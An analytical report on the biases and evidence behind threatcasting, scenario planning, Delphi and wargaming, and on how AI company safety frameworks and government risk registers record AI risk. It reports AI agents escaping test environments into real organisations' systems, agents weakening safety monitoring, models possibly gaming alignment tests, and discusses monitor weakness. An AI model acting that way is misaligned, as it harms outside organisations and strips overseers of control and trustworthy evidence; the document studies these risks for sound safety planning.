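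The designers built in much of the games' apparent lesson, that a pause depends on Washington, by deciding who was competent and how late the game began. Chance may also have mattered, because the person playing the AI draws its goals from a range that includes harmless and dangerous ones. In the second game the AI sought power. Daniel Kokotajlo thought the China player could have bargained more aggressively. One game of each kind is too few to separate these explanations. The player also doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in the games.

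Repeating a game reduces the effect of lucky dice and unusual players, but it does not correct an assumption shared by every run. League and Dawson (2026) argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that running one language model through a game a thousand times measures that model's habits precisely but does not remove its biases. In their Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened.

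League and Dawson's main game involved two nuclear powers with a border dispute. In an earlier study by Kenneth Payne, models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulations, but League and Dawson's players avoided war, even when one side had extra nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only after the designers gave one side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and unlike Payne they let players invent their moves instead of choosing from a list, so the cause of the different results remains uncertain. They propose a few hundred runs that separately vary the players' goals and how they choose moves.

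That is a better remedy than simple repetition, and language models make it practical. For human games, organisers could at least play the scenario once with their most doubtful assumption reversed. They should also vary the players, whose backgrounds affect their choices. Players also usually feel they ought to act, whereas real officials often wait. As another precaution, an outside expert questioned Intelligence Rising's three facilitators about what they had seen, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues still relied on the facilitators' own impressions.

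The table lists the main biases and the evidence for each remedy.

| Method | Main bias | Direction of error | Remedy | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatcasting | Detailed stories seem likely | Too high for the story, often too low for routes nobody described | Ask about each step separately, in counts out of 100 | Good for simple questions, untested on AI harms |
| Scenario planning | Imagining a future makes it seem likelier | Too high, especially for change | Have other people estimate probabilities, and check that they add up to 100% | Weak: one trial of training that included a similar warning |
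| Delphi | Pull towards the majority | Either way, with too narrow a range | Collect independent estimates, then share reasons | Moderate: a randomised trial, though teams had other help |
| Delphi | Wishful answers | Too low for harms | Ask separately what panellists want | Good for the bias, weak for the remedy |
| Delphi | Panel choice and specialists' optimism | Depends on the panel | Add a second panel of outsiders | Mixed |
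| Delphi | Dropouts | Unknown | Publish the leavers' answers | None |
| Wargaming | Designers' assumptions and choice of players | Towards the ending the rules favour | Vary the rules and players between runs | Weak: a few small comparisons |
| Wargaming | Sponsor's interest, rank and umpire's power | Towards the sponsor's plan | Use outside players and an independent umpire, and keep the original results | Weak: case histories only |

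## Whether exercises change what organisations do

People who use scenarios can accept that their stories are biased and still defend the exercise as preparation. But preparation involves several steps. At the imaginary bank, an exercise might convince the head of fraud that cloned voices are dangerous. She still has to persuade the board to pay for a transfer cap, someone has to install it, and the cap has to stop a theft. Most research covers only the first step, whether participants changed their minds.

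### Experiments on scenario planning

Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, found only three earlier experiments on whether scenario planning changes managers' judgement, all of them with students. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker's business students gave wider ranges around their forecasts after using scenarios, which suggests they had become less sure, but he had no comparison group. In 1996 Kuhn and Sniezek included a comparison group and found that psychology students who used scenarios became more confident. In a 2013 experiment, scenarios made management students less sensitive to how a problem was worded. The students also rated their own decisions more highly, but self-ratings are weaker evidence.

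Some scholars doubt that such experiments can show much. Henry Mintzberg argued in 1977 that a laboratory removes the complexity that determines how organisations behave. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues reply in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (2023) that doctors test a drug on its own even if they expect it to work best alongside other treatment. Their ideal experiment would choose managers at random, then assign only some of them to do the planning. They think no study has done this, partly because the two groups would work in the same company and talk to each other.

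Phadnis and colleagues studied experts in a setting closer to real planning, at three one-day workshops hosted by American transport agencies that wanted advice on which roads, railways and ports to fund for the next 30 years. The experts included company executives, government planners and consultants.

A few days beforehand, each expert said whether the agency should make each investment and how confident they were. The researchers then assigned each expert to one of several scenarios, with a similar mix of employers in each group. Each group discussed its scenario and voted on the investments with poker chips. The experts then answered the original questions again, and once more after hearing about the other groups' scenarios.

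By the end of the scenario exercises, 55% of judgements had changed at a state transport department and 69% at an ocean port. Average confidence at the port barely changed, from 81.1% to 81.4%. The scenarios made some experts more confident and others less, so they did not reliably reduce overconfidence.

Everyone at the workshops used scenarios, so there was no comparison group. A judgement counted as changed even if an expert only moved from "highly certain" to "somewhat certain", which people may do whenever they answer the same question twice. Random wavering is a less likely explanation for the fall in support for the investments at the state department, from 80% to 73%. But a day of talking to other experts might have had the same effect without any scenarios.

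The third workshop, at a federal agency, came closest to measuring a decision. For each of 13 types of infrastructure, 27 experts chose among four ways of spending money, which ranged from committing to specific projects to setting funds aside for that type.

| Way of spending the money | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to specific projects (least flexible) | 65% | 50% |
| Second option | 15% | 15% |
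| Third option | 12% | 23% |
| Set funds aside (most flexible) | 7% | 11% |

Scenario planners would hope for this shift towards flexibility, since money not yet committed can be spent to suit whatever happens. However, the statistical test treated the 351 answers as if they came from 351 different people, so the result is less certain than it looks. The experts were also not accountable for their recommendations, and the study did not track what the agency later spent.

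### One scenario, and people who are already sure

Phadnis and colleagues also measured the effect of seeing a single scenario. At the port, when experts changed their minds about an investment that their group had judged useful in its scenario, 63% of the changes were in the investment's favour. Across all investments, the figure was 47%. The comparison is slightly circular, because the experts whose opinions changed had also voted on what was useful. But it is consistent with the reasonable worry that threatcasting, and tabletop exercises built around one crisis, may prepare people mainly for the scenario they have just seen.

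Experts who were completely certain before the workshop changed 37% of their judgements after one scenario, compared with 71% overall. Part of this gap may come from the scale, since experts who were already completely certain could not become more certain.

Healey and Hodgkinson (2024), in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, found a similar pattern in a business game whose players had to change strategy to succeed. Players who imagined different futures for their industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy and switch to the winning one. The exercise helped less if the old strategy had served a player very well. The study measured what people did, but only in a game designed so that switching was the right choice. In a real company, a vivid scenario can also lead people to abandon a strategy that was working.

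Researchers still disagree about why scenarios change minds. Schoemaker suggested that they work through the conjunction fallacy, the same error that makes detailed threatcasting stories seem too likely. On this view, the error can help correct overconfidence, because a manager who is too sure of one future may take another more seriously when its details make it convincing.

Derbyshire and colleagues wrote that neither Phadnis's workshops nor their own experiment had replicated Schoemaker's finding. Schoemaker objected that they had misdescribed the workshops as contradicting him. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) replied that failing to replicate a result is different from finding the opposite. The workshops were a weak test of Schoemaker's idea because they measured confidence in recommendations, whereas he had measured the width of forecasts.

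### One word in the instructions

Scenario planners usually ask for outcomes that are extreme but still plausible, as the bank did when it chose the ends of its axes. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, tested whether the word "plausible" widens the range of outcomes people consider. They recruited 264 graduates online and randomly assigned each of them one of three words. Participants studied either simple or complex diagrams of causes and effects, then gave a high and a low value for future UK house prices and for monthly COVID-19 deaths in England. The table shows the average gap between the high and low values.

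| Word used | House price, simple | House price, complex | Deaths, simple | Deaths, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | £66,413 | £85,378 | 5,123 | 5,172 |
| Plausible | £100,123 | £82,857 | 4,032 | 10,739 |
| Surprising | £174,251 | £212,619 | 39,935 | 10,120 |

For house prices, "plausible" had little more effect than "probable", while "surprising" roughly doubled the range. The results for deaths are much less consistent. A few enormous guesses probably explain the figure of 39,935, and with the complex diagram "surprising" produced a slightly narrower range than "plausible".

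The change is worth trying because it would require no extra resources from a workshop. But participants in the experiment worked alone for about 20 minutes on one step of a process that normally takes a group several days. A wider range is also not necessarily better, since anyone can widen a range by guessing wildly. The experiment measured estimates, so it cannot show whether a bank that imagined more surprising frauds would protect itself against them.

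### What reviewers found, and what helps

A review of the wider literature, the European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), by RAND researchers, covered 52 studies and also found "little compelling evidence" for the large claims people make about scenarios. The few studies that looked for effects mostly found scenarios useful. Only one linked them to an organisation's results, reporting higher profits among British water companies and IT consultancies that used them. But as Phadnis and colleagues point out, successful firms may be more likely to do scenario planning.

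Balarezo and Nielsen (2017), in *Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention*, reviewed 137 articles and found too little evidence of results, much of it from practitioners describing their own projects.

The European Environment Agency's review gives some reasons why a good exercise may change nothing. Managers may reject a scenario that shows a threat they have no workable answer to. In government, responsibility for a problem is often split between departments, so it may be unclear who the exercise is for. Short-term pressures can also crowd out long-term plans, which no scenario method can prevent.

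In *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, Frith and Tapinos (2020) assumed that scenario planning can work and asked how. They used realist synthesis, a way of looking for the conditions under which a method has its effect, and drew on published accounts and three workshops that Frith ran in the English health service. The conditions they identified include support from leaders, enough time, a mixed group, and a setting in which people feel safe to disagree. They cite one project that failed despite the facilitators' efforts because of how the chief executive behaved towards her senior managers.

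These conditions are sensible, but Frith and Tapinos studied changes in participants' thinking. Their questionnaire asked people how far they agreed with statements such as that the detailed analysis "helped me to see things differently". Most workshop participants agreed that the scenarios had affected how they saw the future. People who have just spent a day on something with their colleagues may agree out of politeness, and even sincere agreement does not show that the health service did anything differently.

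An organisation could check some of the conditions before it pays for an exercise. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* compares a successful project with a failed one and argues that interviews beforehand can help show how receptive an organisation will be. Warning signs include managers who defend a failing strategy, put off a hard choice or leave it to someone else. In *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, Schoemaker and Phadnis (2025) now advise linking scenario planning to an organisation's other practices, because its insights may otherwise go unused. This is a significant concession from two men who have worked on the method for years. Wack had the same problem with his first scenarios at Shell.

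### Two pandemic exercises

Governments rehearsed for a pandemic shortly before COVID-19, which makes it possible to compare what they learned with what they did.

In October 2016 more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day British exercise about an influenza pandemic. The scenario began in the seventh week of an outbreak that could cause 200,000 to 400,000 deaths. The exercise report concluded that the country's plans and capacity were not sufficient for a severe pandemic. A particular concern was social care, which would struggle to look after patients discharged early to free hospital beds.

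The report listed 22 detailed lessons, and by June 2020 the government had finished work on eight of them. As part of this work, officials had drafted emergency legislation for an influenza pandemic, which became the basis of the Coronavirus Act in March 2020. Other work stalled, partly because preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal took staff away.

The American exercise, Crimson Contagion, ran from January to August 2019 and involved a dozen states. In its scenario, travellers bring a new influenza virus from China, and 586,000 Americans die. Players were confused about which federal agency was in charge, and found that the country could not quickly make enough protective equipment and medicines. The shortage of masks was already known, since the government had never fully replaced the masks it handed out in the 2009 influenza pandemic.

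The first reports from Wuhan came about four months after the exercise ended, which gave officials enough time to settle who was in charge but not enough to build factories. The White House later told the *New York Times* that it had responded to the exercise with an executive order on influenza vaccines, but that order did not address masks.

The table separates what the exercises failed to foresee from what governments failed to act on.

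| Problem in 2020 | Raised by an exercise? | Action beforehand | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK needs emergency powers | Yes, Cygnus | Officials drafted a bill | None |
| UK social care cannot cope | Yes, Cygnus | Incomplete | To act |
| UK needs quarantine and contact tracing for a coronavirus | Yes, Exercise Alice | Little | To act |
| UK considers a national lockdown | No | None | To foresee |
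| US runs short of protective equipment | Yes, Crimson Contagion | Little | To act, with months to do so |

Exercise Alice was a smaller British exercise in February 2016 about MERS, a disease caused by another coronavirus. Its participants discussed quarantine and contact tracing, so some people in the British government had imagined a pandemic like COVID-19. But most planning assumed an influenza pandemic, which the government did not expect to be able to stop. Cygnus started in the seventh week of its fictional pandemic, so its players had to manage the consequences of a widespread outbreak and had no chance to try to stop it.

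The UK COVID-19 Inquiry concluded in July 2024 that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic, partly because of the national risk assessment. It recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with the findings published within three months. The government had published the Cygnus report only in October 2020, after a newspaper had obtained it. Publication makes it easier for outsiders to ask which lessons haven't been acted on, but it doesn't provide the money or staff to act on them.

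In December 2019 South Korea's disease control agency rehearsed its response to a family falling ill with an unknown pneumonia after visiting China. An official told Reuters that the similarity to COVID-19 was luck, but that the exercise had saved a lot of time in developing tests and finding cases. The rehearsal may deserve only a small part of the credit, because South Korea had reformed its laws and laboratories after a serious MERS outbreak in 2015, which allowed the agency to act within weeks on what it learned.

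None of these cases shows what would have happened without the exercise. Britain might have drafted its bill anyway, and a country that takes pandemics seriously will probably both hold more exercises and prepare better.

### The evidence for AI

At least one AI response plan has a clear link to exercises. In 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held two tabletop exercises on AI security incidents with other agencies and technology companies. In January 2025 it published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which it said the exercises had helped to shape. The playbook explains what companies can tell the government about an attack on an AI system and what the government will do with the information. However, sharing information under the playbook is voluntary, and its existence does not show that anyone has responded to an incident faster because of it.

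Attention from powerful people is weaker evidence that scenarios change decisions. In May 2025 the US vice-president, JD Vance, said in an interview that he had read *AI 2027*. Few scenarios reach such an influential reader, but his reading it doesn't show that it affected policy. GO-Science's scenarios have a more definite route into decisions, and a list of policies that departments changed after testing them against the scenarios would be useful evidence of their effect.

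The accounts of Intelligence Rising and RAND's Day After exercises record how players behaved during a game. An example of a changed decision would be a government whose officials played in RAND Europe's sessions later setting a threshold for declaring an AI crisis and saying the exercise was the reason. A player's remark that the session was eye-opening would not show that a decision had changed.

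A before-and-after questionnaire would be an improvement, but the transport workshops show its limits without a comparison group. A fairer test could use a waiting list to create one. Suppose 40 banks want to play a game about AI fraud. The organisers choose 20 at random to play this year, and the rest play next year. After ten months, someone who does not know which banks have played checks which ones have capped transfers. With the board's permission, the same person then phones each bank using a cloned voice to see whether the cap holds.

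If 12 of the 20 banks that played had a cap, compared with 8 of the 20 that were waiting, the organisers could not be confident that the game had worked. With so few banks, a gap at least that large would arise by chance roughly one time in five or more if the game had no effect. They would need more banks or a larger effect. The design would still avoid a problem with all the pandemic examples, where organisations that chose to rehearse may already have been more willing to prepare.

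## Whether the methods suit the risk registers of AI companies and governments

To keep what they learned from the game, the 20 banks that played it would each have to record it in their risk register. A lesson recorded there has an owner and a review date, while one in an exercise report may have neither. But the owner has to reduce a whole scenario to one row and add a likelihood, and the four methods are much more useful for filling in some fields than others.

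### What AI companies publish

AI companies may keep ordinary risk registers internally. Their safety frameworks are the closest public equivalent, but these cover only a few very severe harms. Most frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model could make a harm much more likely, and describe the safeguards the company plans for each threshold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has unusually clear rules for choosing which harms to focus on. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if the risk it creates passes five tests.

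| Test | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can trace a causal path from the AI to the harm |
| Measurable | Tests of a model can track its potential to cause the harm |
| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Net new | Nobody could cause the harm in the same way, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of 2021 |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly undo it |

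Three capabilities passed OpenAI's tests for inclusion in its framework: helping with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. The tests also help explain why the framework omits unfair decisions by automated systems, which were already happening before 2021, and chatbots that worsen a mental crisis, which harm people one at a time. OpenAI may deal with such harms elsewhere, but someone who treated the framework as a full risk register would overlook them.

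The "measurable" test is the hardest to defend, since a harm nobody can measure may be just as dangerous as a measurable one. OpenAI partly compensates with a separate list of "research categories", capabilities that do not yet pass all the tests. In April 2025 the list included models that undermine the safeguards placed on them. About 18 months later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened its safety monitoring, a failure the company had named in advance.

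OpenAI says it chooses harms with help from its own research, academics, industry bodies and the US government. Its description doesn't mention scenario planning, threatcasting, Delphi or wargaming. A causal path to a severe harm is a scenario, so OpenAI is using scenarios without explaining how anyone thought of them. A reader can't tell whether the company looked for a second path to the same harm, as Rowe and colleagues recommend.

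Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds, which cover known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. Criminal hacking, which OpenAI tracks, has no threshold of its own. Anthropic promises to explain in each risk report how it chose the threats, but its list of required contents does not specify a method for choosing them.

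An appendix to the policy comes closer to scenario planning. It describes several competitive situations and what Anthropic would do in each. For example, if Anthropic had a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, it would delay development as needed until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. A planner could test the list by asking what Anthropic would do if the evidence about competitors were unclear, which is probably the most likely case. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often not have enough information to know which situation it is in, and would then have to use its judgement.

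The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework works in much the same way. The company's researchers look for paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then work out the minimum capability the model would need to play a part. This is close to backcasting, although Google DeepMind does not use the word. The harms the framework covers include manipulation as well as weapons, hacking, automated AI research and misalignment.

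The table shows how far the OpenAI and Anthropic documents fill the fields of an ordinary register.

| Field | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Description | A threat model for each tracked capability | Threat models, some with specific pathways |
| Likelihood | Mainly whether a model has reached a threshold | Words such as "unlikely" |
| Impact | A minimum number of casualties or amount of damage | "Catastrophic", in the word's plain meaning |
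| Controls | Safeguards for each threshold | Safeguards in place, with a discussion of how well they work |
| Owner | Company leaders, advised by a safety group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Review | Periodically, or after significant news | A new report every three to six months |

The likelihood field is the weakest. A threshold concerns what a model can do, and a model's ability to help with an attack is only one step towards an attack. OpenAI plans to assess how likely severe harm is once its safeguards are in place, but a threshold alone would be a poor guide for comparing the likelihood of AI hacking with that of, say, a fire at a data centre.

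### What "low risk" means

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues through a series of claims. Two of these are that unknown, severe misalignment across a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" and that, if it did exist, the company would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

Readers could infer very different risks from those words. If one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 2% and "somewhat likely" to mean 75%, the chance that the misalignment exists and nothing stops the catastrophe is at most 0.5% (0.02 × 0.25). For a reader who takes them to mean 10% and 55%, the limit is 4.5% (0.10 × 0.45), nine times as high. Tetlock made the same complaint about "might happen", and here the vague words are in a document that a company uses to justify releasing its models.

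Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low, up from "very low" in February. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the rating as their best guess, but mainly because they judged the models not capable enough to do such damage. They put less weight on safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

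That last doubt matters a lot for a register, because a clean test result is weak evidence of safety if a dangerous model would probably have passed too. Suppose a company starts with a 10% chance that its model is dangerous, and its checks find nothing wrong with 90% of safe models and 70% of dangerous ones. After a clean result, the chance of danger falls only to about 8% (0.07 ÷ 0.88). These figures are invented, but the same problem affects any entry that rests on a failure to find something.

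A risk rating that depends on what models can't yet do becomes outdated when a better model arrives. The risk's owner should therefore record the reason for a low rating beside it, such as "Low, because the model cannot hide its actions for long", so that the next owner knows what to check.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November, written by colleagues of theirs who had far more access. These reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was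 low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Outsiders and the company can agree on the risk and still disagree about whether a warning sign has appeared. A more precise threshold helps but is difficult to write. One of Anthropic's tests for automated research is whether AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. In April 2026, five weeks after publishing a new version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) had to clarify that this meant the progress of AI itself and not researchers' productivity. If models normally become nine times better in a year by some measure, doubling the pace means they become 81 times better (9²), far more than most people would guess from the word "double".

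Companies are also finding it harder to show that a model is below a threshold. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was less confident about an unreleased model in its August report than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities in its upcoming Astra model. A register with only "crossed" and "not crossed" cannot record this result, so it needs a "cannot rule out" entry and a rule for what happens next. Treating that entry as "crossed" is the safer rule, though it may delay a harmless model.

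### What laws and the EU's code require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes furthest towards requiring scenarios. It is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to list the risks its most advanced models could pose to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also consider four risks even if its list omits them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; hacking; and harmful manipulation.

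For each risk it identifies, the company then develops scenarios in which the risk comes about, deciding how many are appropriate and how detailed to make them. It uses the scenarios to build a model of the risk, then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, in numbers or in words. The Code therefore separates developing scenarios from estimating probabilities, which is sensible given how much a vivid story can raise people's estimates.

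The Code also suggests gathering information through expert panels, past incidents and forecasts of trends. A company could run a Delphi study for this, but it could also hold a few interviews instead. More unusually, the Code requires companies to estimate when one of their models will pass the next risk threshold they have set. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution and draw on other people's forecasts. Someone could score these estimates in a few years if the companies or the EU's AI Office published them.

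The list of four compulsory risks can correct a company's own choices, because it stops the company from dropping a risk that it finds awkward. In April 2025 OpenAI moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework and into its other policies. But harmful manipulation is among the risks in the governance framework that OpenAI (2026) published in May to explain how its practices fit the Code and California's law. A fixed list still leaves out any harm that its writers missed.

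California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, is less specific about method and lets developers choose how to look for catastrophic risks. Large developers must publish how they set thresholds for these risks and how they assess whether their models have reached them. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in damage, through means such as help with weapons, an attack carried out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's control. Developers must also cover risks from models they use only internally.

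From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026. It is the first state to require annual independent audits, which start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can check whether a company followed its framework, but that check will not reveal harms the framework omits.

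This is a real danger because the rules are partly based on the companies' own documents. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for the Californian, New York and European rules. If several companies overlooked the same harm, lawmakers who copied their categories could overlook it too. The open-ended list in the European code offers some protection and is where a scenario workshop would be most useful.

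### Rating the worst case

Government registers cover far more than AI, so officials have to compare harms that have little in common. Officials and experts estimate the likelihood of each reasonable worst-case scenario in the UK's national register and rate its impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). The impact score covers deaths, costs, disruption to essential services and other damage. In the 2023 edition, more than 1,000 deaths counted as catastrophic.

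The register gives the likelihood of the worst-case scenario, which a reader can easily mistake for the likelihood of any such event. Suppose there is a 60% chance of an AI-assisted attack on at least one British hospital over two years, but only a 2% chance of the worst-case scenario, an attack that closes 20 hospitals for a week. The register would show 2%. That is the right figure for planning a national response, but a hospital manager might wrongly conclude from it that attacks are rare.

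AI fits this format badly. The 2025 edition of the register had no separate entry for it, but the government included AI in its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, which describes 26 long-running challenges without placing them on the register's matrix of likelihood and impact. A good argument for this is that AI is often a cause of other risks rather than an event in itself. Listing an AI-assisted cyberattack on the power grid under both AI and cyberattacks, for example, would exaggerate the danger.

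But spreading AI across other entries can hide how much it raises the total risk. Suppose the register contains ten independent risks, each with a 2% chance, and AI doubles them all to 4%. Every entry stays in the 1% to 5% likelihood band, so the grid doesn't change, yet the chance that at least one happens rises from about 18% to 34%. Someone needs to be responsible for AI as a shared cause. The science department's separate AI register, which Dan Jarvis mentioned in Parliament, could meet that need if its owners regularly compare it with the national one.

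The UK COVID-19 Inquiry found that Britain prepared for the wrong pandemic partly because this method had left the government relying too heavily on one influenza scenario. That scenario had roughly the right number of deaths. The register's entry for other new infectious diseases was a better match for COVID-19, but its severe version in the 2017 edition involved only up to 100 deaths.

The Inquiry recommended that assessors move away from single worst-case scenarios to a wider range, and that they consider prevention, how risks combine, and the effects on vulnerable people. Scenario planners have argued for something like this since Wack. But three or four scenarios for each of the register's 87 risks would mean writing and updating roughly 260 to 350 scenarios. A government could reserve the extra work for risks whose likely form is most uncertain, and AI would be an obvious candidate.

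Switzerland's 2020 national risk analysis already describes each of its 44 hazards at three intensities (considerable, major and extreme), although the Swiss rate only the major one. They estimate how often accidents and natural disasters occur, but for deliberate attacks they rate plausibility instead. This means they don't have to estimate how often terrorists will decide to attack, but nobody can directly compare the likelihood of an attack with that of an earthquake. The British approach allows that comparison, but its likelihoods for attacks may be little better than guesses.

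Neither register explains how to find new threats. *Putting the Lid on the Devil's Toy Box* (Fox, 2018), a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, proposes a process for this that combines several of the methods. A team scans for new technologies, brainstorms short outlines of attacks, has a red team challenge them and ranks the results. It then turns the top 12 into full scenarios and ranks them again. Fox wanted the team to include science fiction writers, much as the West Point threatcasters included a comics writer.

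Ranking the outlines before anyone writes a full story is a good idea, because it takes less work and well-written dialogue can't affect the ranking. Fox describes the result as an ordered list for setting research priorities, not for justifying a budget. If the list ranks an AI-designed virus above a swarm of drones, it doesn't show whether the virus is twice as dangerous or 100 times as dangerous.

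A government would also struggle to fill in an AI entry without the developers' help. In RAND Europe's exercises, officials depended on what the developer chose to share. Shamir and colleagues report that the officials lacked a baseline assessment of how exposed critical infrastructure was to AI-enabled attacks, so they could not decide what to protect first. The suggested remedies include using public funding and government contracts to obtain more information. A ministry could use both before any crisis and enter what it learns directly in the register's impact and controls fields.

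### One entry, worked through

Suppose an AI company wants a risk register entry for an agent that leaves its test environment and enters an outside system. This has happened to several companies, so the company can draw on real incidents as well as imagination. All the figures in this example entry are invented.

| Field | Invented entry | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Description | During a hacking test, an agent reaches the internet through a wrongly configured server, mistakes a real firm for part of the test and copies its customer records | Incident reports, then scenarios for variations |
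| Causal path | A route out exists, the agent uses it, the attack works and nobody stops it in time | Backcasting, then tests of the agent in a sealed network |
| Likelihood | 4–65% within six months | Test records, then separate estimates from a Delphi panel or forecasters |
| Impact | £5 million, or £200 million if the system belongs to a hospital | Contrasting scenarios, costed by outside specialists |
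| Warning signs | A test server contacts an outside address, or an agent tries to leave in more than 1 in 10,000 sealed tests | Threatcasting flags, rewritten with numbers |
| Controls | A network block that the agent can't change, an alarm that stops the test, a plan for contacting victims | Technical tests for the block, a tabletop exercise for the plan |
| Owner | Head of model testing | Management |
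| Review date | In three months, or before any new model or test supplier | The pace of change |

The description should begin with real cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. One outside partner had built all four tests.

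In the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Mythos 5, the internet connection was deliberate. A team that had read only the earlier cases might miss this and assume that the danger always begins with a mistake. A scenario exercise is useful here because participants can look for routes that nobody has reported yet, each of which may need its own control. For example, an agent might persuade a tired engineer to give it access, or leave instructions in a file that another agent with internet access later reads.

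Because the agent already exists, the company can learn more about the causal path by running it in a sealed copy of the network and watching what it tries than by holding a wargame in which a colleague plays an agent that will do anything to finish its task. The response is harder to test without people. A two-hour tabletop exercise would show whether staff know who can stop every test at three in the morning, who is allowed to tell the regulator, and how to reach the victim. After an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal, the government did not find out for months, so the response part of the entry needs practice too.

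To estimate the likelihood, the company looks at past tests, but the published rates differ by a factor of nearly 10,000. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. Anthropic's first search of its own records covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins, or about one in 47,000.

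The two figures measure different things in different models. The institute had turned on internet access, and its count includes any unsanctioned action that affected outsiders. Anthropic counted only unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and searched transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. An expert who has seen only one of these figures could give an estimate that is off by several orders of magnitude, so a facilitator should show the panel both and ask which was produced under conditions closer to those of the company's own tests.

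The company then estimates the steps separately. It expects to run 50,000 tests in six months, and thinks one in 1,000 will have an accidental route to the internet, which makes 50. In each of those, the panel puts the chance of a break-in between 0.2% and 2%. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one break-in is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance in each exposed test and n is the number of exposed tests

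With 50 exposed tests, this gives about 10% at the low end and 64% at the high end.

But mistakes in test setups probably come in groups, as they did in the four Anthropic cases. Suppose that instead of 50 scattered errors there is a 5% chance of one faulty template that exposes 1,000 tests. The average number of exposed tests is still 50, but the chance of at least one break-in falls to between 4% and 5%. If the template is faulty, though, the company should expect between two and 20 break-ins at once. The causal path therefore affects the estimated probability as well as the narrative, and a panel asked only "How likely is a break-in?" might never have discussed templates.

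The company's controls could also have gaps that the entry does not show. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in May 2025 Anthropic introduced filters to block help with biological weapons, but that they did not cover the contractor chats until April 2026. A register that listed "bioweapon filters" as a control during those 11 months would have been right that the filters existed, but would have implied wider coverage than they had. The owner should record when someone last tested the control and which systems the test included.

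### Whether to write down a number

A likelihood range as wide as 4–65% can still settle a decision. If a break-in costs £5 million, the expected loss over six months is between £200,000 and £3.25 million. A network block that removes 90% of the risk would reduce that loss by between £180,000 and £2.9 million. If the block costs £100,000, the company should buy it even if the likelihood is at the bottom of the range. If it costs £1 million, the decision depends on where in the range the likelihood falls, so the company has a reason to pay for a better estimate.

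The best argument for a likelihood column is that managers have to divide one budget among many risks, so they compare the risks whether or not anyone writes down a number. Without a written number, the money may go to the most vivid scenario or the one the most senior manager favors. A written estimate at least lets a colleague object that the panel forgot about faulty templates, and lets the company check later whether the estimate was accurate.

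The argument weakens for harms that have never happened. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. She also thinks it is hard to set confident limits on the risk even a few months ahead. Companies report results on alignment tests, but training may have taught their models to do well on the tests without becoming safer.

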